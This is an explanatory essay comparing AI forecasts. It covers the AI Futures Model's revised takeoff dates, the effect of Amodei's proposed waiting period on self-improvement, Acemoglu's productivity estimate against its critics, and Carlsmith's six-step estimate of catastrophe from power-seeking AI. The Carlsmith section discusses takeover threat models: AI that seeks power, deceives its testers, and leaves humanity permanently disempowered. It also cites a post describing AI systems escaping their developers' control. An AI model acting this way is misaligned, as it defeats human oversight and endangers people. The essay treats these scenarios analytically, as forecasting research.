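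Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup that large by November. The authors called the result very unexpected and looked for mistakes in the parameters and the structure, but reached no firm conclusions. In the meantime they kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. All the authors now thought that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down.

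The team had put its probability on record, so it had to admit that METR's report was a surprise. An essayist who had written that "AI is speeding up research, but not dramatically yet" could have accepted the report without having to do so. But the new forecast relies on runs that were rare outliers in the model, and selecting those runs doesn't explain why the world resembles them.

The number that caused the upheaval is disputed. The speedup would be less than about 1.4x if Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share is right, and nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is needed to explain the acceleration at all. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3x and 3x, and readers have little information to narrow that range because of Anthropic's redactions.

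Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought many people were correcting for their failure to update earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. He also warned that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the forecast date a lot.

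### How much time would a waiting period buy?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a law on advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow down without stopping. One principle was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

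Anthropic would try a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had also postponed pretraining its next model until at least January.

The AI Futures Model could already simulate training runs, so its users could put numbers on these measures almost immediately. Lifland did so the next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A day later, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for superintelligence (ASI):

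| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The company's research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can presumably use six more weeks of ideas.

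The waits buy so little because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, and that model is only slightly behind. An invented example makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose each new generation of AI takes 12 months of research at the original speed, and each generation doubles the speed of research once the company may use it. With a two-month wait, the first two months of work on every later generation go at the old speed:

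| Generation | Months without a wait | Months with a two-month wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 22.5 | 25.5 |

Each wait of two months costs one month, because the older model does half as much as the new one would have done. In general, so long as the research takes longer than the wait:

delay per generation = wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

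If a new model makes research 10 percent faster, a 60-day wait causes a delay of five or six days. These delays add up over the generations, so the total can be longer than a single wait, as it is in the published estimates. The wait also has a larger proportional effect as progress speeds up. In the example, it makes the second generation 17 percent slower to arrive and the fourth 67 percent slower.

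The published figures depend on several assumptions:

- In Lifland's estimate for the longer wait, the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption.
- His 14-day estimate requires the wait to continue throughout takeoff, whereas Anthropic has adopted it alone and as an experiment.
- Companies really keep the new model away from capabilities research. Amodei's proposal would still allow safety research with it, and the same finding can sometimes serve both.
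- Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions, and he describes them as highly uncertain.
- The model's account of takeoff is roughly right, including how fast AI acquires research taste.

The first assumption exposes a gap in the proposal. Amodei's rule applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves a lot to whoever interprets "significantly". Depending on the interpretation, a company that improved its AI in many small steps might never have to wait, or might have to wait for each step. Someone can write the rule without noticing this ambiguity, but they have to choose an interpretation to simulate it.

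The estimates also suggest that the wait would slow AI less than a reader of the proposal might expect. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". They compare their estimated four-month delay with the extra year or two that he hoped, in an earlier essay, slowing down might provide. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably need to be somewhat longer, because the 60-day wait produced less delay per day of waiting than the 14-day one.

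That comparison is a little unfair to Amodei. He proposed 60 to 90 days as a starting point, and listed pacing the frontier as a separate principle from the speed limit. A wait may also have benefits unrelated to the date of superintelligence, such as giving people time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it helps design the next one. Lifland supports the idea partly because it would give companies practice slowing down.

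The charge that these posts lend authority to a contested model is also partly fair. Three weeks before Lifland did his calculation, his own team had reported that events had fallen in the far tail of the model's forecast and that it didn't know why. Gould and Bostock's result agrees with his, but they used the same model, so the agreement shows little more than that they all ran it in much the same way. "126 days" is also far too precise for a headline, because nobody can predict the arrival of superintelligence to within a year, let alone the effect of a rule on that date to within a day.

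But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the model. In the invented example, a wait can't delay AI progress by more than its own length per generation, however fast AI improves. A 60-day wait would have to apply to more than six generations to delay progress by a year, even if the older models contributed nothing during each wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, it would take about twelve generations.

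Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also started from a rough count of generations. He assumed six more after self-improvement takes off, so a 14-day wait for each would total at most 84 days. He called the proposed wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought that slowing to 85 kilometers an hour was a closer comparison.

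Amodei could accept all these estimates and still defend the wait as a first step, because his disagreement with Lifland is about how much time is enough. Amodei hoped an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Model has no parameter for how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely.

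## A low estimate under the same scrutiny: Acemoglu's productivity calculation

Most of the modelers discussed so far expected AI to transform the world, often within a decade or two. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, expects it to make little difference to the economy in the next ten years. His calculation is short enough to do on a phone. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in April 2024 and published in a journal the next year, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over a decade.

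Total factor productivity (TFP) is what an economy produces relative to the labor and capital it uses. If a country makes 1 percent more with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 1 percent. American TFP grew about 2 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s but has grown only about 0.5 percent a year since the 1980s, according to Acemoglu (2024), in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*. He estimates that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to that growth. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, had forecast that generative AI would raise world output by 7 percent in a decade.

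### Four numbers multiplied together

Acemoglu started from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. Applied to AI, it gives:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If firms find a way to do 1 percent of the economy's work 10 percent more cheaply, TFP rises by about 0.1 percent. Acemoglu split each half of the formula into two inputs and took values from published studies:

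- **Exposed tasks, 20 percent.** Eloundou and colleagues had estimated which tasks a language model could help people do much faster. Those tasks account for about a fifth of output.
- **Share of those worth automating, 23 percent.** This comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. At the costs of the time, American firms would have found AI worthwhile for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do.
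- **Saving on labor, 27 percent.** This is the average from two experiments, one on office writing (40 percent) and one on customer service (14 percent).
- **Labor's share of the cost of these tasks, 53.5 percent.** AI saves workers' time, but not the cost of the buildings and equipment they use.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6 percent of tasks, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of 14.4 percent. The product is a total gain of 0.66 percent. The 2024 draft used a labor share of 57 percent, which raised the gain to 0.71 percent, the figure in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

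Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, with results that are easy to judge. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no clear measure of success, so he expected AI to save less on it. Allowing for that, he lowered his estimate to about 0.55 percent.

### The same formula with other published numbers

Two months after the draft appeared, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different values into the same formula. Their result was 0.68 percentage points a year, or 6.8 percent over the decade. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page where readers can enter their own values, shows the two sets of inputs side by side. The last column here shows what happens to Acemoglu's result if only that input changes:

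| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving on labor | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| All four | | | about 10 | 6.8% |

Nearly half of the tenfold difference, on a logarithmic scale, comes from disagreement over the share of exposed tasks, which has little to do with how fast AI will improve. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from a study of the abilities each job requires, not its individual tasks. Two studies that assessed individual tasks, including the one Acemoglu used, each found a little under 20 percent. Using that figure with Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs gives 0.23 points a year, about a third of their estimate.

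The wider definition may also be inconsistent with the other inputs. Aghion and Bunel raised the average saving, but it should fall if three times as many tasks count as exposed, because the additional tasks are presumably less suited to AI.

Aghion and Bunel had the better argument about the share worth automating. Acemoglu kept it at 23 percent for ten years, which amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel used projections by Svanberg and colleagues, in which the share rises to about 50 percent if costs fall by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they fall by half each year. The 22 percent came from a 2022 study of computing prices that Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote. He used the same rate when he reran Bio Anchors, but later withdrew it as too slow. So 50 percent could be too low, although computing is only part of what a firm pays to automate a task. Both sides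 also applied a result about computer vision to AI in general, a weakness Aghion and Bunel acknowledged.

The estimated saving on labor depends on which experiments are included. Acemoglu excluded one in which programmers' productivity rose 56 percent, because its task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel included it. They also used a gain of 25 percent instead of 14 percent for customer service, because workers there improved after their first month with the AI tool.

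Aghion and Bunel called 0.68 their median estimate, but it comes from baseline values they chose within a range for each input, not from the middle of a distribution. Together, the ranges allow anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. The baseline for exposed tasks is near the top of its range, and the one for labor savings is at the top. Using the midpoint of every range would give 0.43. Readers can check this because the paper includes the ranges, but someone who sees only the word "median" would have no reason to.

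Their other estimate doesn't use the formula. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, the gain is 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s, the gain is 0.8. But this only replaces one guess with another, that AI resembles electricity or computers.

### What no choice of inputs can fix

The formula covers existing tasks that AI makes cheaper. Even if AI did all the labor in Acemoglu's affected tasks for free, the savings would be 53.5 percent of the cost of 4.6 percent of tasks, so TFP would rise by only about 2.5 percent over the decade. The formula gives a large number only if AI is assumed to affect a large share of all work. Acemoglu accepts this, and told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that huge gains from automation would require something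 close to AGI, which he doubts is near.

Acemoglu's estimate leaves out new tasks, meaning work that AI might let people do for the first time. He considers them the best thing AI could offer, but he left them out because he doesn't expect them to come from the AI that companies are building. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he said that nobody yet knows where they will come from. He also warned that some new uses of AI could have negative social value, so they might add to measured output while leaving people worse off.

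Cheaper production raises growth only until every firm has adopted the technology, whereas faster research can keep growth higher if it lastingly increases the supply of new ideas. Takeoff models focus on the case where AI speeds up its own research. Acemoglu conceded that AI might revolutionize science, or come to affect far more than 4.6 percent of tasks, but he thought neither likely within ten years, and he pointed out that very few American companies were using AI. Aghion and Bunel also left out research, and said their estimate might therefore be a lower bound. The two papers' estimates differ by a factor of ten, and neither includes the mechanism that people who expect explosive growth consider most important.

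**AI that improves during the decade.** Aghion and Bunel could allow for some improvement by raising the share of tasks worth automating, but the formula still gives each task a single cost saving. Jones and Tonetti argue that this misplaces the gain from automation. A firm that switches from workers to a machine when their costs become equal saves nothing by switching. It gains afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the sectors Jones and Tonetti studied. At 3 percent a year, a task automated today would be about 26 percent cheaper in ten years than if people had continued to do it. That is almost the same as Acemoglu's 27 percent, so the historical rate of improvement wouldn't change his estimate much. A much faster rate would change it substantially, but the formula has no term for the rate of improvement.

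Acemoglu's calculation has no growth rate for AI, whereas Cotra's forecast included one for algorithms that turned out to be far too low. Acemoglu's critics therefore had to notice the omission before they could argue about what the rate should be.

Other economists have changed the structure of Acemoglu's calculation as well as its inputs. Filippucci, Gal and Schief began with his method and arrived at 0.3 to 0.9 points a year (abstract in himaginary, 2025, *奇跡か伝説か?*). An earlier presentation of their work shows that they added links between industries and the shift in spending towards sectors where productivity grows slowly. Jonathan Haskel replaced tasks with firms' investment in software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe (MS2Discovery, *Distinguished Visiting Speaker*).

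### The evidence by late 2026

The data don't yet show which inputs were better. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) found that firms were adopting AI quickly, but that most used it little or not at all. The effect on national productivity still looked small to them, and they attributed a recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, read a large upward revision to the productivity figures in March 2026 as a sign that AI was already contributing.

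Even if everyone agreed about the statistics, they would do little to support Acemoglu's forecast. An extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year is far too small to detect in national data, so seeing no change would fit his forecast, but it would also fit a large gain that arrives late. Aghion and Bunel noted that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. But in 2024 they suggested that AI's effect would probably appear within a few years, so each further year without a visible effect counts against their forecast.

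Anthropic estimated from its users' conversations that AI could add 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) finds that this estimate and Acemoglu's roughly agree on the share of tasks but differ on how much AI speeds up each one, whereas the share of tasks had mattered most in the comparison with Aghion and Bunel. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) concludes that economists disagree because of their assumptions and measurement problems rather than because their data conflict.

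Neither side has published a new estimate since. In May 2026, Digital Today reported that Acemoglu's view had hardly changed in two years. Aghion and Bunel repeated their 2024 results in *Ignore the doomsayers*. In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), Acemoglu said he would take AI more seriously as a remedy for weak productivity if it could automate about 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks. Aghion and Bunel's own baseline is below that threshold, at 30 percent (60 percent times 50 percent).

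*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, provides the newest set of inputs, in three scenarios that run to 2030. In the modest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7 percent in six years, about what Acemoglu expected in ten. In the extreme one, AI affects half of all tasks and TFP rises by 13.4 percent. When the full model adds innovation and investment to the extreme scenario, economic output is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030. Multiplying the four inputs alone would not reveal this growth rate. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline.

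### How the figure was quoted

People often quoted Acemoglu's result with at least some of its assumptions. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article from MIT's business school, Walsh explained that about a fifth of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would profit from automating about a quarter of those. The economist Tom Cunningham's table of growth forecasts (Cunningham, 2025) lists the 4.6 percent of tasks beside the result. The formula has only four factors, so it fits in a paragraph, unlike the Bio Anchors model.

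But the assumptions sometimes changed when others cited the estimates. BNP Paribas said the gain would stay around 0.7 percent even if AI fully automated every exposed task. Acemoglu had counted only 23 percent of those tasks, and counting them all would have raised his result to 2.9 percent. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a table for investors, gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year instead of 0.68. It also lists among their key assumptions a boost to innovation, which they had explicitly left out.

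The claim attached to the task figure has also changed. In 2024 Acemoglu wrote that AI could "meaningfully" affect 4.6 percent of tasks within a decade. According to the summary at the top of *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of his July 2026 essay, AI will be able to replace less than 5 percent of work completely. The later claim is much weaker, since AI can affect much work without fully replacing it, but the nearly identical percentage makes it look like the same forecast.

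Acemoglu's estimate is also easy to misread because sources use different units. Haskel and Corrado give it as 0.12 points a year because they are discussing output per worker, which rises by more than TFP does. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* sets his old figure of 0.71 percent, a productivity gain over ten years, beside scenarios in which output grows by 18 percent every year. The easiest figure to confuse with his is the 0.7 from his closest critics, which is for a single year, while his 0.7 is for a whole decade.

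## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of catastrophe from AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy as Cotra did, multiplied six probabilities to estimate how likely people are to permanently lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Acemoglu could take his four inputs from published studies, but Carlsmith had no such studies, so he judged each probability himself. He arrived at about 5 percent and called the figure subjective and highly unstable. He published it anyway because he thought numbers would help people disagree productively and a phrase like "significant risk" wouldn't.

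A dozen reviewers and a group of superforecasters then went through Carlsmith's argument and gave their own probabilities. This makes his estimate a good test of whether breaking a question into parts shows where people disagree.

### The six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain by having power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so Carlsmith worried that a system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to take power and keep it.

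Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true:

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
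| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for most of these numbers. He allowed a 20 percent chance that strong incentives would be missing, because collections of specialized systems might do most of the work that seems to need a planner. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that is safe in every possible situation, since today's methods reward good behavior without giving developers control over the goals behind it. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the AI was deceiving its testers.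 A trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control, and people might respond to it with recalls, laws or treaties.

The report doesn't show all of his reasoning. The 65 percent for the first step came from a forecast of AI progress that he didn't discuss, though he invited readers to substitute their own. He also had two general doubts. The first was that the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such stories about the future usually turn out wrong. The second was that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts "hazily" within the six probabilities, so readers can't separate their effect from the rest of his reasoning.

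When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. Some readers thought 5 percent sounded too confident. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that it means being 95 percent sure that no such disaster will happen.

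In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new values for the steps. If he changed only one, it must have been either the difficulty of building safe systems or the chance that a trillion-dollar failure grows into a takeover, and he must have raised it from 40 percent to at least 78. Raising any other step to 100 percent would leave the total below 8 percent. Readers can't tell from the total whether he changed his mind about engineering, about how well society responds to an emergency, or about several steps at once.

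*AI Probability Trees*, a post with an interactive diagram of Carlsmith's estimate, still shows his original six probabilities, with a warning that he no longer fully endorses them.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and twelve of them let Carlsmith publish their comments in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their overall estimates differed by a factor of nearly four million, from 0.00002 percent by the philosopher David Thorstad to more than 77 percent by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works.

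The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of four of the reviewers and the superforecasters, who answered later. Daniel Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, David Wallace is a philosopher, and the engineer is an anonymous member of an AI research team.

| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
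| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. That is a catastrophe | 95% | 98% | – | 70% | 98% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 65% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Wallace and the engineer both ended at 2 percent, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought that if they did, and the next two steps also came true, serious damage was almost certain. The engineer thought the systems were very likely to be feasible, but expected people to learn from early warnings before anything cost a trillion dollars. If faster AI progress led Wallace to raise his first probability to 90 percent, his total would rise to about 15 percent.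 Raising the engineer's first probability, even to 100 percent, would bring the total to no more than 2.5 percent. Readers could not have seen these differences if each had only written an essay calling the risk "low but real."

Thorstad's estimate is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two steps account for a factor of 32,000. He put the probability that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones at 0.1 percent, and the probability that a failure would permanently disempower humanity at 0.5 percent. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that they could keep people powerless forever.

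The reviewers as a whole also differed most on these two steps, but only if the most extreme estimates are included. Without Thorstad and a second anonymous reviewer, who put the probability of humanity losing power at far less than 1 percent, the reviewers differed most on whether the systems will be feasible by 2070 (10 to 90 percent) and whether they will do a trillion dollars of damage (10 to 95 percent).

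The superforecasters' answers are even more informative. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave the superforecasters a survey much like the reviewers'. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's answers on a shared platform, and settled on final figures in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

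The superforecasters' total was lower than Carlsmith's, 1 percent against 5, but they were more worried than he was about the first three steps. They disagreed with him mostly about whether people would contain a dangerous AI, and hardly at all about whether anyone will build one. Multiplied together, their answers to the first three steps give a 42 percent chance that power-seeking systems will be feasible, in demand and much easier to build than safe ones, compared with his 21 percent. If those steps come true, Carlsmith's remaining probabilities imply a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, while the superforecasters' imply 0.5 percent.

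The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. They gave only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for the systems in Carlsmith's first step. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure they differed enough to explain the gap.

Identifying where they disagreed did little to resolve the disagreement. Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters but gave no new figure. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to defer to their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. They gave 40 percent for the last step and he gave 95, but he thought that step was largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill counts for less. He suspected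 that much of the dispute was over how to weigh considerations both sides already knew about, which is hard to argue about. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which four months of discussion also failed to move either side much.

### Does splitting the question push the answer down?

Soares thought Carlsmith's total was so low partly because the estimate was split into six steps. He was applying Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy", which had been used to explain Nate Silver's 2 percent estimate for Trump. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares showed how much a tendency to choose middling probabilities can lower the total. If each of *n* steps gets about 50 percent, the total is about 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's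 5 percent is between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

The other part of the fallacy, treating the steps as unconnected, can also lower the total. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to be careful or careless, and a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong. Each has a 90 percent chance of going wrong if the developers are careless and a 10 percent chance if they are careful. Taken separately, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the four gives 6.25 percent. But once the first thing has gone wrong, the developers are probably careless, so the second has an 82 percent chance of going wrong. By the same reasoning, the third has an 89 percent chance and the fourth a 90 percent chance. The correct total is 33 percent, more than five times as high.

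Grossi (2025) makes a related point in *What are the odds?* about a newer model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Grossi argues that because the model's layers depend on one another, someone with no idea how likely each layer is should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

Forecasters can also overlook other routes to catastrophe. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident, even though nobody found it attractive to use. Carlsmith had already called his total a lower bound for this reason and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

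Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a long list of conditions, while survival needed only one of them to fail. A forecaster could just as well do the reverse. In Soares's example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which makes the chance of survival 22.5 percent and the chance of catastrophe 77.5 percent. Lifland made a similar complaint in his review. He wanted the argument to cover how humanity reaches a safe situation, as well as how it avoids one particular disaster.

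Carlsmith had expected some of this. His report lists the main worries, and an appendix gives a three-step version, 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6 percent. In a reply on the forum page for his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that not splitting a claim into steps is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once.

Carlsmith developed the point in his answers to Soares. Some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, a forecaster should break that into parts and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith thought the skill lies in finding a claim's actual parts. If one underlying cause connects several steps, such as Trump being a much better campaigner than people thought, the forecaster should make that cause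 a separate step. He also challenged the survival argument. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with mediocre researchers and an easy problem, so the claim that it needs all three conditions must have a probability below 100 percent.

Both of them were partly right. Carlsmith's three-step total is almost the same as his six-step one, but this is weak evidence against Soares because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent. Soares gave 77 percent with three steps and 69 percent when he quickly filled in all six. Kokotajlo's six steps multiply to 44 percent, well below his overall estimate of 65 percent, though that estimate also allowed for things outside the steps. The effect of using more steps seems real, but all of these gaps are small next to the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77. Soares said so too, and spent most of his review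 on the substance.

The steps also help to find that substance. Soares thought very few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so he saw the fourth and fifth steps as almost the same event, with little chance of a useful warning between them. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He expected such a disaster to lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that continued the research. But he found the pandemic example fairly compelling, and said he had been thinking about revising the probability that a trillion-dollar failure becomes a takeover to reflect a closer link between the two. That may be part of why his total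 later rose above 10 percent.

Forecasters can update this kind of judgment as incidents happen. In *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, another step-by-step estimate, the writer returned to the numbers after a year in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control several times. Companies and governments were trying to change their procedures in response. The writer still doubted that developers could catch a rogue superintelligence in time, and gave 30 percent on that step. But the incidents had made it look more likely that dangers would appear gradually, and the writer was more optimistic about this step than a year earlier. (The two decimal places in the title are another matter.)

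### "Dissolving AI Risk" and the choice of average

Soares thought the steps made the risk look too small. The next year, Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) used the same steps to argue that most people were overestimating it, and put the risk from out-of-control AI at 1.6 percent. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was then offering prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI, estimated a 15 percent chance of catastrophe once AGI exists.

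Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from three online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. They gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed AGI would exist and had no 2070 deadline. Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together, so it might combine one person's view of incentives with someone else's view of containment. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why we might see no alien civilizations even if the average estimate of their number is high.

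A smaller example shows what this does to the numbers. Take four steps again, but this time suppose that each one separately has even odds of being 10 percent likely or 90 percent likely. There are sixteen equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations out of 16 | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 | 7.3% |
| Four | 1 | 65.6% |

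The mean of the sixteen totals is 6.25 percent, but the median is 0.81 percent. One low probability makes the whole product small, and a high one can't offset it because multiplying by 90 percent still lowers the product. About two thirds of the mean comes from the combination in which every step is at 90 percent.

The median is the risk for a typical combination. Someone who doesn't know which combination is real should use the mean as their probability of catastrophe. The mean is about one in sixteen, mostly because of the few very dangerous combinations.

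For the headline, Bates used a third kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you convert each probability into odds (20 percent becomes 1 to 4), multiply the odds together, take the nth root, where n is the number of probabilities, and convert the result back into a probability. In the small example it gives 0.88 percent, close to the median. There is some evidence that this method works well for combining different people's forecasts of the same event, but Bates applied it to combinations of answers that no single person had given.

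Readers quickly objected in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*. One described a game with two coins, which you win if both come up heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent, which averages to 25 percent. If winning pays $80 and losing costs $20, the game is worth playing. The geometric mean of odds puts your chance at about 9 percent, so anyone who relied on it would decline to play.

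Another commenter used only Bates's own output. In 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute more than 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percent, to the overall probability of catastrophe, which seems to rule out 1.6 percent as that probability.

Bates replied that people should look at the whole distribution instead of any single average. He compared the problem to buying a house in an area where one electrician is known for faulty wiring. The house has a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year if he wired it and a 1 percent chance otherwise, so it makes more sense to find out who did the wiring than to insure against the average risk. Similarly, more than half the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent and about one in twenty had a risk of at least 50 percent, so it would be valuable to learn which kind we live in. This is a good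 argument for research, but it doesn't justify using 1.6 percent in the first line of the essay.

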